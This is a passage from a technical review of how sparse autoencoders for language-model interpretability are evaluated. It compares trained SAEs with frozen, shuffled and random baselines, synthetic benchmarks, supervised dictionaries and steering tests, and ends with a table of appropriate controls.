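- Soft-frozen decoder: the output directions can move, but their cosine similarity with their starting values has to stay at 0.8 or more.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activity thresholds and the decoder.

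They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs trained on the same data. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
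| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, copies some latent values from one word to another. For example, after a good edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages the success rates for changing one attribute and preserving the others.

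A language model described each latent and then used the description to predict which passages activate it. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, which was 90% for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 70%.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They call this a criticism of the metrics, "not a verdict against SAEs". But their main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE does about as well as the trained one on editing and interpretability, but much worse on probing with five latents.

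The trained SAE is also more accurate at the same L0. Its unexplained variance is 0.148, and the three baselines have about 1.5, 3 and 3.5 times as much. Across both models tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.

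Some of this accuracy is possible without learned directions. A frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance with uniformly random directions and 57% with random directions drawn to match the correlations between the activation's coordinates. Soft-frozen SAEs of newer designs explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs. A newer SAE could therefore beat a ReLU SAE at equal L0 without learning better directions.

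### How random the baselines are

A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature of the model. In 2,304 dimensions, r and f are almost perpendicular, so training can move the latent to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Bushnaq and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a match when they compared dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.

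They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which limits similarity with the feature to about 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the scores for one-latent probing and editing fell less, from 0.659 to 0.637 and from 0.728 to 0.681. This is better evidence for their argument than the main experiment, because the latents had much less freedom to learn.

The editing score has a different weakness, which is that an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it fails on the attribute it should change and succeeds on all the others. On Llama 3 8B, one version of the frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing in all three runs. It still averaged 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. We can therefore learn almost nothing from similar editing scores on that model.

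### Shuffled and fully random SAEs

The closest thing to a reply is an experiment by David Chanin in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin made two damaged copies of a trained, public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has an L0 of about 125. One copy has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other has random weights and an activity threshold that gives the same L0.

| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random |
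|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR removes the latents associated with a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how much less a biased profession classifier relies on that cue. TPP removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

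Shuffling the decoder has no effect on probing or interpretability, because both depend only on when latents are active. A frozen-decoder SAE has a trained encoder, so it is not a random baseline for these two tests. The frozen-encoder SAE is the fairer baseline, and it did worse on both.

The fully random SAE did worse than the trained one on every test, so the metrics detect some of what training adds. But its probing accuracy of 0.744 could seem respectable without the trained SAE's score for comparison. The experiment doesn't refute Korznikov and colleagues, because training can adjust part of each of their baselines.

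An earlier study by Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead and still found interpretable SAE latents. A commenter on the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the automated interpretability method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect patterns in the text that the model never learned to use.

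### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the total number of features and the approximate number in each activation.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For example, only three features had a BatchTopK SAE latent with a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

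Those low percentages count every feature equally, whether it is active on 6% of the samples or on three in a million. If the recovered 7 to 9% were the most common features, they would account for 50 to 59% of all feature occurrences. The data are also so crowded that if we projected an activation onto every true direction, dozens of absent features would have larger projections than a typical present one. TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the features can be found, but an SAE that fails here might still do well on less crowded data.

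Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide larger and more realistic artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To decide which features are present in a sample, they draw a random number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution, with some correlation between features. Feature i is a candidate if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature should occur and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A feature that should occur in 40% of samples has a threshold of 0.25, and one that should occur in 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29. Because the numbers are correlated, some features tend to occur together.

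Most features also belong to one of 128 family trees. A child can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be present at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The strength of a child rises and falls with that of its parent. (The probabilities include a correction for the candidates that these rules remove.) The activation is then

$$a = b + \sum_i c_i\, d_i,$$

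where b is a constant vector, $c_i$ is the strength of feature i (zero if it is absent) and $d_i$ is its direction. On average, 34 features are present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. To measure how well an SAE recovers the features, they pair each latent with a different true feature and average the pairs' cosine similarities. They also compute an F1 score, which is high when latents are active on the samples that contain their paired features and inactive on the rest.

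Five SAE designs were trained with L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly add the latent that best fits what is still unexplained, explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. They explained more variance when the features were more crowded, apparently by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. This design would have ranked first in a comparison based only on L0 and explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance but recovered features best, with an F1 score of up to 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contain information that even the best SAE doesn't capture.

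Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so it is too early to say which design recovers features best.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Chanin used the same artificial data to check whether SAEs that recover more of the true features get higher benchmark scores. The test covered 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values (15 to 45 in steps of 5). Chanin added three damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder, and an "oracle" made of the 4,096 most common true features with their exact strengths.

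Chanin built artificial versions of three kinds of benchmark. In the probing benchmark, for instance, a task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether two features are present together. The table shows the rank correlation, across the 35 trained SAEs, between benchmark scores and average similarity to the true features. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order as their similarity to the true features.

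| Benchmark (number of latents used) | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAEs (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing ranked the SAEs reasonably well, but with 16 latents nearly all of them scored above 99% on single features, so it barely separated the good ones. TPP was unrelated to feature recovery at its standard setting of ten latents. It tracked quality better on features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn, although those features should have served as a negative control. SCR looked acceptable with ten latents, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, it tended to give better SAEs lower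 scores. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this experiment can't validate them.

The two measures of recovery also favour different values of L0. As L0 rose, the F1 score fell for four of the five designs because latents were active on too many samples, while the similarity between directions stayed level or rose slightly. Probing scores follow direction similarity more closely than they follow F1, because the classifier can learn a threshold that ignores weak activity. A good probing score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has the right number of active latents.

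Chanin checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents, TPP and SCR got worse. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Repeated tests of one public SAE show how much one-latent probing scores vary by chance. If we test two SAEs once each on five tasks, their scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. With 113 tasks, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, averaged over three runs, so the larger set of tasks would have given a clearer answer.

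### From artificial data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that passing their benchmark is a minimum requirement for SAEs. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the artificial data is built to satisfy it. If an SAE fails there, we shouldn't expect it to succeed on a language model. Several of the benchmark's results also match those on real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs score well despite reconstructing activations poorly, and trained classifiers outperform SAEs.

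This argument works only if the artificial data are easier than real data in every way that matters, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a level of overlap that they estimate a billion features would cause in a model like Gemma 2 2B. If the real number is much lower, the artificial data have too much overlap, which makes them harder in that respect. They are easier in other respects, because real features can also lie on circles or other shapes, and may have structure that no one has thought to include.

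Some results depend on the test setup. TopK's near-perfect recovery in the simple test did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained SAE as those of other designs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the correlation between SCR with ten latents and feature recovery was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features occurred 1.5 times as often. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs. Artificial data are better for exposing a bad metric or finding out why a method fails than for predicting which SAE will work best on a language model.

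### Supervised dictionaries

For a well-understood task, we can build a good dictionary by hand and compare an SAE with it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work found that the model relies on the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order of the two names.

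The supervised dictionary has one direction for each possible value of these attributes. The direction for the recipient "Mary" is the average activation on prompts with that recipient minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Every activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions, one per attribute, so L0 is 3. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, we subtract $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $u_{\text{Alex}}$. The edit succeeds if the model makes the same prediction as it does with the actual activation from a prompt about Alex.

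Makelov and colleagues made similar edits with SAEs by removing one latent and adding another. The TopK SAEs had three active latents, like the supervised dictionary, so the two matched in both L0 and the number of changes per edit. These SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary, especially when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit regardless of what the latents seemed to represent. SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did much worse, even though the model performed the task well using their reconstructions. Those trained on general web text did even worse.

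A sparser dictionary could pass this test without representing the attributes separately. With about 100,000 latents, an SAE could have one for every combination of two names and their order. L0 would be 1 and the reconstructions would be nearly perfect, but swapping the single active latent would replace all three attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes, because with a good dictionary an edit can change the recipient without replacing everything else.

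They also tried an SAE with a frozen random decoder, which was significantly worse at editing. This agrees with the frozen decoder's lower editing score on Gemma. Learned directions seem to matter when a test uses the output directions and allows few changes.

The main limitation is that someone has to know the relevant attributes in advance. An SAE that describes the task correctly in terms of other attributes could get a low score, although the free choice of latents reduces this risk. The method also takes a lot of effort for each task, and so far it has mostly worked on sentences that follow a template.

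### Interpretability scores and steering

Interpretable latents should also be useful for tasks such as steering, which means adding a latent's output direction to the residual stream to make the model talk about a concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. A language model judged whether the steered text included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

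They compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE is always better for steering and 0 if there is no relationship. Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs. At matched sparsity, the relationship was weaker on average:

| L0 | τ, all sampled latents | τ, selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
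| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.54 is statistically significant, and each level has just 15 SAEs. Interpretability scores may therefore help predict steering for very sparse SAEs, but there is little evidence that they do at higher L0.

For the last column, Wang and colleagues selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Steering scores roughly doubled or rose further, but τ over all SAEs fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability doesn't matter for the latents that steer best. However, they compared the steering scores of the selected latents with the interpretability of each SAE as a whole. This doesn't settle the question, because the selected latents could be more or less interpretable than the rest.

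The weak relationship makes sense because steering uses only the decoder direction. In Chanin's test, shuffling the decoder left the interpretability score unchanged, but it would ruin steering.

### Choosing a control

The right control randomises the part of the dictionary that the claim is about and keeps L0 the same.

| Claim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Learned directions make the description sparser at equal accuracy | Frozen decoder with directions that match the activations' correlations, at several values of L0 |
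| The units respond to meaningful patterns | Frozen encoder, or random weights with a matched L0 |
| The patterns come from what the model has learned | The same method applied to a model with random weights |
| A unit's output has the effect that its label suggests | Shuffled decoder, with a test that edits or steers the model |
| The method finds the true features | Artificial data with a perfect oracle, under several assumptions about the features |
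| The units separate the variables of a known task | Supervised dictionary with the same L0 and a limit on the size of edits |
| One dictionary scores higher than another | Several training runs and repeated tests of each |

These controls could also be used to compare different kinds of units. Korznikov and colleagues note that their baselines would work for transcoders, but have not tested this. Neurons have no separate dictionary to freeze, but we could randomly rotate a layer's neuron activations. If the rotated coordinates gave circuits as small and accurate as the neurons do, the neurons' sparsity would have little to do with their privileged basis. For parameter subcomponents, a similar test would fix their input directions at random values but still train VPD's large auxiliary network, which selects the subcomponents. This would help show how much of VPD's accuracy comes from the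 subcomponents and how much from the auxiliary network.
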